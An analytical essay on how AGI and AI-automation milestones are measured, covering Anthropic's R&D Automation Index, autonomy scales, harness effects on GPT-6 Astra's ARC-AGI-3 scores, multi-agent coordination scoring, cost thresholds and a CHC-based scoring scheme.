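Anthropic reported later that month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI proposed in June. At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. It works with little or no human involvement only at level 5, "autonomous".

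Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human help. So if autonomy means working without human help, the relevant figure is 0% rather than 26%.

More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, but this figure combines two levels because it includes the 26% that Claude leads. The remainder, at least 64% of the work, is at level 3.

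The index is sensitive to where the rater draws the line between "close human direction" and supervision with corrections. If the rater moved a tenth of the level 3 work up to level 4, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%, even if Claude and the staff did nothing differently. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective".

Claude also did the rating, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic sampled internal work records from July, including Slack messages, and listed about 15,000 tasks. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels.

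A separate copy can catch some careless mistakes, but it may share the first copy's habits of judgement, such as giving an AI credit for a plan that a researcher had already outlined in conversation. Human raters would have their own biases. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a survey of how staff used the company's models for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The index covers 15,000 tasks, which largely avoids the problem of a small sample, but nobody outside Anthropic has shown that its ratings are well calibrated. Outside researchers could check this by rating a few hundred of the tasks from the same records, without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, according to Raj in *AI is now building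 AI*.

The index doesn't measure how much human time the work still takes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, suggests tracking how researchers allocate their time. An AI may well be leading a task whether supervising it takes nine hours or ten minutes. But if the task used to take a researcher ten hours, the company saves only one hour in the first case and nearly ten in the second.

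### Does permission to act alone count?

An agent may also stop for a person because its owner requires it to, whether or not it needs help. Published scales of autonomy treat this differently. Lassiter and Bent compare several:

- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels used for self-driving cars. Their scale runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can perform all tasks without oversight.
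- Morris and colleagues describe the AI's role, which progresses from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent.
- Feng and colleagues (2025) describe the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can read the activity logs but can't intervene.
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, asks who decides on an action. At the lowest level the system only makes recommendations. Above that, it acts if a person approves, then acts unless a person stops it, and finally acts without any human involvement.

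Feng and colleagues argue that designers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. For example, if the owner of an accounting agent requires it to ask before every payment, the agent is at the OECD's second level. If the owner removes that requirement, the agent may be at the fourth, even though its ability to work out the right payment hasn't changed. An incompetent agent can reach the top level in the same way.

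The same tick box could greatly change an agent's score on the AAI scale. If an approval counts as an interruption and the agent needs one every ten actions, its raw score with a cap of 200 can't exceed 0.05, though the same agent could score 0.80 without the approvals.

People often give agents less freedom than the agents could use. Anthropic found that the longest runs of its programming agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have learned to trust the agent with more, or to give it larger jobs.

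Permission to act without approval is some evidence of capability, because owners remove approvals once an agent has proved reliable. But owners also remove them to save money, and laws may require them even for agents that never make mistakes. Morris and colleagues don't require deployment in their definition of AGI for a similar reason, since legal and ethical obstacles can keep a capable system out of use.

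A capability gate should therefore test what an agent does when it has permission, and should distinguish between reasons for stopping it. Evaluators should count an answer to a question the agent couldn't resolve as help, but not an approval that changes nothing. They should report blocks by security software separately, because a block doesn't help the agent finish its task but may prevent harm that would otherwise have counted against it. Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through an automated monitor, which blocked about one in 47,000 in August, according to Mint.

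Evaluators can apply this distinction without removing safeguards. Suppose the accounting agent proposes 100 payments, and its supervisor approves 97 unchanged and corrects three. The agent needed approval for every payment, but it got 97% right without help. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it would give any agent a perfect score, so evaluators need to check a sample of the approved payments themselves.

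## Is the thing measured a model, a model with its software, or a team?

An accounting agent that proposes payments to a supervisor combines a language model with software that gives it the invoices, stores its notes and makes the payments. The firm may run several copies, with one matching invoices and another checking the matches, and the supervisor corrects some of the results. A gate that requires a score of 80 at accountancy has to specify whether that score applies to the model alone, the model with its software, the group of agents, or the agents and the supervisor together.

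Most tests need software to present the task to the model and carry out its answer. Evaluators who want to compare bare models therefore give each one the same minimal harness. They may still be testing more than the model, because a company can add software on its own side of the connection, where outsiders can't see it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the choice of what to measure can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a set of unfamiliar games, each shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words or numbers and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration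 and kept 110 private, 55 of which it uses to test companies' models.

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public, and ten people tried each game. It kept only games that at least two of the ten completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If five people finish, the third most efficient sets the baseline. With *h* as the baseline and *a* as the machine's number of actions, the score for a level is

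*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the foundation stops the attempt there. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a machine that matches the baseline on the first four but needs twice as many actions on the fifth scores 75% for the game.

The score counts only actions in the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a machine is not penalized for computation between moves, so it could compute for an hour before each key press and still match the baseline.

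A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the foundation tested Astra on the 55 private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

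| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard harness keeps the notes that the model writes in its replies. OpenAI examined this harness in July and reported that it discards the model's private reasoning after every action. It also drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 pictures of the grid at one character per cell.

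The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the history grows too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI had already tried both settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

It isn't clear how much each setting contributes. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that much of the gain came from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Evaluators could measure each setting's effect by changing one at a time.

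With the standard harness, Astra scored only half as much at low reasoning effort as it did with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the standard harness preserves.

### Which result should count?

The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, so its results are easier to compare. After the launch, people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits to the same mistake in its own coverage and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. Evaluators can read those notes, but they can't see the private reasoning that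 the adapter preserves.

The foundation had reasons to distrust specialized harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one of these other games but stayed at 0% on another. The gains from the Duke harness therefore carried over to one game outside the original three, although *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

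A harness can also contain the answers. The foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. What is being measured then includes the people who made those moves, even though they are absent during the test.

The adapter contains nothing about the games. OpenAI says that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, use the same two settings. TNW contrasts the "assembled system" that scored 99.9% with the model that OpenAI sells, but customers can buy the settings with the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says that rival developers cannot access the adapter, while TNW says that it uses documented features open to any developer. Both may be right, because developers can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a rival would have to build equivalents for its own models.

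The adapter's result seems more relevant for a comparison with people. The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that erases the model's reasoning imposes a handicap that none of them faced. Astra also used the adapter in the runs where it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The standard result is better for comparing models under identical conditions, although those conditions may disadvantage a model trained to rely on retained reasoning.

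The choice of harness affects whether Astra passes only at some thresholds. Both of Astra's scores are above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, although that estimate comes from the easier public games. At a threshold of 80%, Astra would pass with the adapter but fail with the standard harness.

Other harnesses add more than memory. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built a maze solver for one game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, but had scored 30.2% without it.

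A gate could allow any harness finished before evaluators choose the tasks. This would permit general improvements to memory but make it hard to include solutions to particular games. ARC Prize now publishes separately labeled results for the standard harness and the provider's adapter.

### How the AAI scale scores coordination

The AAI scale makes the choice of unit part of the gate, because a "baby AGI" has to work better as several agents than as one. For each task, Chojecki starts with the difference between the best team's score, *C*<sub>team</sub>, and the single agent's score, *C*<sub>1</sub>. This difference alone would be unfair to strong agents, since one that scores 0.90 can't gain more than 0.10. He therefore divides it by the room left above the single agent's score:

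*s* = (*C*<sub>team</sub> − *C*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *C*<sub>1</sub>).

If the team does worse than the single agent, *s* is zero. Evaluators average *s* over all the tasks and multiply the result by 1 − π, where π is a penalty for teams that get stuck. π is the share of runs that end in an unresolved conflict or a loop, plus a quarter of the share with too much chatter and a quarter of the share with repetitive messages. If 20% of runs end in a loop and nothing else goes wrong, an average of 0.60 falls to 0.48.

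With no penalty and anchors at 0 and 1, a team must remove half of the single agent's shortfall to reach the 0.5 threshold for "baby AGI".

| System | Alone | Best team | Coordination score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Passes |
| Strong agent | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.40 | Fails |
| Strong agent, made worse at working alone | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 | Passes |
| Flawless agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Fails |

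The strong agent is better than the weak one both alone and in a team, but it fails. If its developer made it worse at working alone, it would pass, and would even reach the threshold for "full AGI". A team can't improve on the flawless agent, so that agent's coordination score is zero, which makes its AAI-Index zero too.

Luck can also raise the coordination score, because Chojecki uses the best result from several team sizes. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 alone, and teams of two, three, four and five agents are really no better. If measurement error typically moves each team's score by 0.02, the best of the four will appear about 0.02 better on average. That gives a coordination score of about 0.2, which is what level 2 requires.

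The default rule for chatter may instead be too strict. It penalizes a team that sends more messages per action than the median for a single agent. But a single agent has nobody to message, so unless evaluators count its notes to itself, almost any message would exceed the limit. Every team run would then receive a penalty of at least 0.25, and the weak agent's 0.60 would fall to 0.45 or lower, below the threshold.

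One group of proposed tasks, MultiCrew, conflicts with the formula. In these tasks, a team of agents has to divide a project into roles such as design and review. Where the rules require separate roles, one agent may not take on all of them, so evaluators would have to break the rules to get the single-agent score that the formula uses for the same task.

### Should a definition of AGI require teamwork?

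Chojecki thinks a coordinated "legion of agents" is more likely to produce AGI than a single agent or model. How people work together gives this some support. No individual can build an airliner, and companies have someone other than the bookkeeper audit the books because people tend to miss their own mistakes. A system that can divide up work, hand it over and settle disagreements can take on projects that a lone worker could not complete. Chojecki's description of "full AGI" includes directing teams of both agents and humans.

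However, organizations achieve more than individuals largely because they have more labour. Chojecki's test removes this advantage by giving the team and the single agent the same total budget, so each agent in a team of ten gets a tenth of it on average. The team's remaining advantages are specialization, independent checking and working in parallel.

People also specialize because nobody has time to master every profession, a limit that may not apply to a machine. If one agent can do the work of an accountant, a lawyer and an engineer, splitting the job among three agents may only add the work of coordinating them. A person who works very well alone and gains nothing from colleagues still has general intelligence, and it seems odd to judge machines differently.

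If a gate is meant to measure results, evaluators could set a threshold for the finished work and a total budget, and let the developer choose the number of agents. The strong agent would then beat the weak one. If the ability to cooperate matters in its own right, evaluators could use tasks that no agent can do alone, such as negotiations in which each side has private information, and score the outcome directly instead of the improvement over a single agent.

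### One agent against several on equal budgets

Whether teams improve on single agents depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, teams whose members messaged each other directly scored 9.2% higher. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every team structure scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

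These are relative changes, so a gain of 80.8% would take a score of 0.40 to about 0.72. If the formula treated the whole financial test as one task, even this gain would reach the "baby AGI" threshold only if the single agent had scored at least 0.38. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If teams gained nothing on half of a battery's tasks, they would need perfect scores on the other half to average 0.5.

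Checking seems to explain part of the difference between teams. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator could check the work first. This supports the argument for organizations with auditors, but not the idea that more agents are always better.

Making a team larger also helps only up to a point. Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his classic book on software projects, that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar pattern in teams of AI agents. The amount of text processed per agent falls as the first agents join, then levels off, and eventually rises as coordination takes more work.

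Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent was more than about 45% accurate. If that holds generally, a coordination gate would become harder to pass as models improve. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, likewise predicts small gains once a system approaches its saturation point. But *PACE* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt a specific threshold. Absolute gains shrink as scores approach the 100% maximum, and high and low single-agent scores usually come from different benchmarks, so the type of task may explain the pattern. Of these, only the type of task could explain why teams did worse than single agents.

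The threshold doesn't seem to hold in customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested, and much cheaper. Customers reveal information one message at a time, so a team can't divide up the work in advance. But the evidence on weak agents is thin, because only two comparisons were clearly below 45%. A model simulated the customers, and changing the simulator turned one tie into a 10-point gain for the team.

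In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. They limited the number of thinking tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces while reasoning, and averaged accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best team design |
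|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.423 |

The teams won only at 100 tokens, too few for any design to reason usefully. Some individual models did do better in teams, however. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.692 alone to 0.719 in the best team on one set of questions, and from 0.428 to 0.458 on the other. If each set counts as one task, Chojecki's formula gives a coordination score of about 0.07 before any penalty, far below 0.5. Even that may overstate the benefit of teamwork, because the token limits were maximums and a team could use more tokens than a single model. In one analysis with the same limit, the related model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as many thinking tokens in a team as alone.

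Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason why teams should struggle. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can see and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees. It also doesn't cover teams whose members find new information with their own tools.

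Real models don't use their context perfectly, so the researchers tested the effect of degrading it by replacing some of the text given to one model with random words. With 30% replaced, the single agent did better than a team that worked through the question in steps, but with 70% replaced, the team did better. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

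A poor harness might make teamwork look more valuable than it is. If an agent loses its reasoning after every move, a team may do better simply because its members write their findings down for each other. The company Symbolica AI built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 in which one agent delegates to others and receives short summaries, and it solved all three games in an early release. Those summaries work much like compaction for a single agent. To measure coordination rather than memory, evaluators should compare the team with a single agent that has the best memory software available.

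## Cheap compared with what?

Giving a team and a single agent the same budget makes the comparison fair, but someone still has to decide how large that budget should be. Suppose a system reconciles a shop's accounts as well as an accountant who charges $90, but each job costs $90,000 to run. The system matches an expert, but no shop will replace its accountant with it. Anyone who defines AGI by its effect on work therefore has a reason to include cost in the definition.

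Definitions set very different cost limits. In the 2023 survey run by the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a system cost up to five times as much as people. A system that outperformed every professional at three times their price would meet the institute's cost limit but not the survey's. Sarma and colleagues leave out the price when they paraphrase the survey, so the $90,000 accounting system would count under their version.

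### Does price belong in a definition of ability?

One objection to a price limit is that a price describes the market for a system rather than its ability. A chess program doesn't play worse when electricity becomes more expensive. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society, and a price limit seems to belong with deployment. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a model with three prices at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the developer's price as an outside website recorded it, and resellers' prices.

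A change in token prices may even reverse which of two jobs is cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, and usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose a model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for one job, and reads 20,000 and writes 30,000 for another. If reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $2, the first job costs 12 cents and the second costs 8. If writing costs $10 while reading stays at $1, the first costs 20 cents and the second costs 32. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that such reversals are possible and concludes that the relative token cost of two tasks is not intrinsic to them.

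*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that at low reasoning effort, output made up only 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. Doubling the output price alone would make the same work cost about 54% more.

The objection is right about dollars, but it doesn't show that ability can be measured without any limit on resources. A simple program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually find a proof of any provable theorem. Nobody would call it a great mathematician, because most of its searches would outlast the universe. So a gate for ability needs a resource limit, though that limit could be set in computation or hours.

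Whether the threshold also needs a price depends on its purpose. A forecast about jobs needs one because employers compare prices, but a safety rule may not, since a government could pay a million dollars for one use of a dangerous capability. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on depends even more on the market, because rivals and customers also affect profit.

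### Tasks per dollar

The AAI scale measures cost on its economic throughput axis, where Chojecki divides tasks per hour at the target quality by cost per hour. The hours cancel, which leaves tasks per dollar. A system that completes one task an hour for $2 gets the same score as one that completes a hundred an hour for $200. Despite the axis's name, speed alone doesn't raise the score, even though it would matter a lot to a firm with a deadline tomorrow.

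Choosing anchors is harder on this axis than on the others. The scale usually puts a single-model agent at 0 and a team of experts at 1. But if the agent completes a task for $5 and the experts charge $500, the agent does 0.2 tasks per dollar and the experts do 0.002, so the anchors are the wrong way round.

Evaluators would then need another upper anchor, and tasks per dollar has no natural maximum. If they chose 0.5, a system would reach the 0.60 threshold for "baby AGI" at 0.38 tasks per dollar, or about $2.63 per task. That figure does not depend on what people charge. Only level 4 also compares the system's cost with that of expert teams.

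### Charging for failures and checks

Chojecki's formula includes the cost of failed attempts, because the hourly cost covers everything the system did, while only tasks that reach the target quality count as completed. It is less clear whether the formula includes the cost of human checking. His accounting rules include operators' time, but a client who inspects the finished work isn't obviously an operator.

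The following figures are invented. An accountant takes an hour to reconcile a set of accounts, charges $90 and always gets it right. A system costs $9 per attempt and is right 40% of the time. The accountant has to check each attempt to know whether it is right, which takes 20 minutes and costs $30. If an attempt is wrong, the system tries again, with the same chance of success.

| What the firm counts | System | Accountant |
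|---|---|---|
| The price of one attempt | $9.00 | $90 |
| All attempts needed for one correct set | $22.50 | $90 |
| All attempts, and checking each one | $97.50 | $90 |

The system needs 2.5 attempts on average for each correct set, and each attempt costs $39 in total, so a correct set costs $97.50 on average. That is slightly more than the accountant's $90, although the system looks ten times cheaper at $9 an attempt. Giving the failed sets to the accountant after one attempt lowers the average cost to $9 + $30 + 0.6 × $90, or $93, which is still more than using the accountant alone.

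Most of the cost is now human labour. Halving the system's price would save $11.25 per correct set, while halving the checking time would save $37.50. A developer trying to meet a cost threshold might do better by making errors easier to spot than by making the model cheaper.

The cost of checking should count for the accountant too. If the firm would also pay $30 for a colleague to check her work, her total cost is $120 and the system is again cheaper. A gate should therefore specify the checking that each side's work needs. Otherwise, the result will depend on which side's checking costs the evaluator remembered to include.

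### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" by the number of copies, their speed and the share of compute they use. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute budget. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to work in any researcher's area of expertise, but they don't have to come up with ideas for experiments or decide which to run.

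The limits scale with the company's own size, so the maximum cost per agent differs between companies. Suppose a company has 200 research engineers and spends $10 billion a year on computing. It must be able to run 6,000 agents for $500 million, or about $83,000 per agent per year. If it doubles its computing budget, the limit rises to $167,000. If it hires another 200 engineers instead, the limit falls to $42,000. An agent that costs $100,000 a year would therefore be a superhuman coder only at the company with the larger budget, even though it programs equally well everywhere.

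This suits the forecast's purpose of estimating when AI will greatly speed up AI research, because one brilliant agent that used the entire computing budget would leave none for experiments. But the definition would be a poor test of whether a machine can program as well as a person.

Lifland and Jurkovic also estimate how much of the wait is due to cost and speed alone. They imagine a system that can do an AI company's actual coding projects at human cost and speed, then estimate how much more progress it needs to meet the 30-fold requirements. Lifland's median is 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months, and Jurkovic's is 6 months. Forecasters from FutureSearch gave 13.5 months. Leaving out cost and speed would therefore make a forecast earlier, though perhaps by less than a year.

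As their starting point, the forecasters estimated by eye from a METR chart that AI systems were about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. "Thirty times cheaper" is therefore also ambiguous, since in early 2025 it might already have been true of a typical task but false of the total bill. Their newer *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) uses a milestone called "Automated Coder", which it summarizes as the full automation of coding.

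### What $300 buys in mathematics

A benchmark of unsolved mathematics shows how much a result can depend on the budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all still open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

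The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but Astra failed 66 times. At $300 per failure, the total is about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per solution, which is more than 40 times what a successful attempt cost.

Epoch AI tried again with larger budgets and different agent setups. Over all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, and the computing cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the five are not a benchmark score, because the budgets, setups and number of attempts varied. Still, Astra would miss a 5% threshold on the official run, at 3%, and meet it on all attempts together, at 7%.

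The cost of solving the same problem varied too. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271 each. With a limit of $100 per attempt, only two would have succeeded.

It is hard to say whether $10,000 is cheap. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest it may be modest for an important open problem. But there is no human price to compare it with, because mathematicians had not solved any of the five problems, one of which dates from 1931. A gate that requires a machine to be cheaper than people works only for jobs that people can already do for a known fee.

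By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Solutions from outside the benchmark didn't have to meet its $300 limit, so the 17 can't be compared with Astra's two.

### How a cost gate moves by itself

Astra almost received an official score of three. OpenAI had not published the model's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software used those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high. One disproof that had seemed to cost a little over $200 actually cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. The disproof was still correct, but Astra would have gone from passing to failing a gate that required three solutions costing at most $300 each.

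The mistake also made the bill look too low. Failed attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572, so the whole run must have cost about $37,000. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra paced its work using a remaining budget calculated from the wrong prices and might have worked differently with the right ones.

A discount can move a verdict in the other direction. With the AAI anchors of 0.2 and 0.5 tasks per dollar, a system that does 0.26 tasks per dollar scores 0.2, below the 0.4 that even level 2 requires. If the provider halves the price, the system does 0.52 tasks per dollar and scores 1, which is enough for "full AGI" on this axis. Chojecki asks evaluators to report how sensitive the score is to price changes, but the thresholds don't depend on that sensitivity.

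Automation can also lower the human fee, just as it can change the wages used to weight tasks. If the accountant's fee falls from $90 to $60, a system that costs $75 per correct set is no longer cheaper than she is. The system could therefore lose the AGI label because its own success drove down her fee. Fixing wages and AI prices at a stated date prevents this, but then the gate no longer shows whether the system is worth buying today.

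### Falling prices and rising bills

How quickly a cost gate becomes easier to pass depends on what people compare from one year to the next.

| What is compared | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a given benchmark score, 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | 3 to 18 times more expensive | Gundlach and colleagues |
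| Price per token at a given capability, 2025–2026 | About 40% cheaper | Zhu |
| Price per token of models already on sale, 2025–2026 | About 7% cheaper | Zhu |
| Price per completed task at a given capability | No decline established | Zhu |

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by their price at the time, then estimated how that cost changed for models with the same score. The cost of a given score fell quickly, but the best models cost more and more to run because they were larger and reasoned for longer. In the researchers' example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much computation, the record score costs ten times as much.

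Three invented models show how most of these findings can be true together. Last year's best model, A, scored 70 and used a million tokens per task at $10 per million, so a task cost $10. This year, model B also scores 70 but costs only $1 per task. Model C scores 90 and charges $5 per million tokens, but it uses six million per task, so a task costs $30. A score of 70 now costs a tenth as much as it did last year, while the best available score costs three times as much. The best model's price per token has halved, and model A is still sold at its original price.

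It matters whether a cost gate applies to a particular system or to any system. Zhu found that the prices of existing models barely moved and that the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026. A system that fails a cost gate today will probably not become cheap enough to pass it later, and a new system is more likely to pass.

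The gap between a 40% fall and a five- or tenfold one is harder to explain. It probably arises because Gundlach and colleagues focused on models that offered the best value at release, while Zhu averaged over the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the annual decline on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. Zhu's data also cover the flat months of 2026, which theirs don't. The number of tokens per task can't explain the gap, because Gundlach and colleagues already include it, and rising token use would make their decline slower than one measured per token.

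Both estimates are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues give such a wide range for software engineering that costs may not have fallen at all. Zhu's result depends on a capability scale built from many benchmarks. Removing six benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it cut the estimated rate of price decline by at least half under two of the three methods for handling measurement error. The removal changed the measured gaps in capability between models, and estimates of price at constant quality depend on the size of those gaps.

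The evidence on completed tasks is the weakest. Zhu had token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and had to assume that each model had used the same number in earlier months. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman (2026), who estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, so Zhu can't confirm or refute it.

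Total spending doesn't show what AI costs per job. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. Companies may be paying more for each job or giving AI more jobs. A cost gate needs the price of one finished job at a fixed quality, including the cost of having a person check it, which none of these studies counts.

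## How are several gates combined, and how certain must each be?

A system can pass one gate and fail another. It may be cheap enough but need too much help, or plan well but remember nothing the next day. Anyone who uses several gates therefore needs a rule for combining the results into one verdict, and must decide how certain each result has to be.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed scoring scheme. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as a well-educated adult's, and tests for it with methods psychologists use on people.

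### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers built the theory by giving many people many tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory sorts abilities into three layers. The lowest layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as working memory. The top layer is general intelligence, which the theory includes because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others.

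Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the middle layer into ten domains worth ten points each. A system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
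| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
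| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models. There seems to be no official score for any model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

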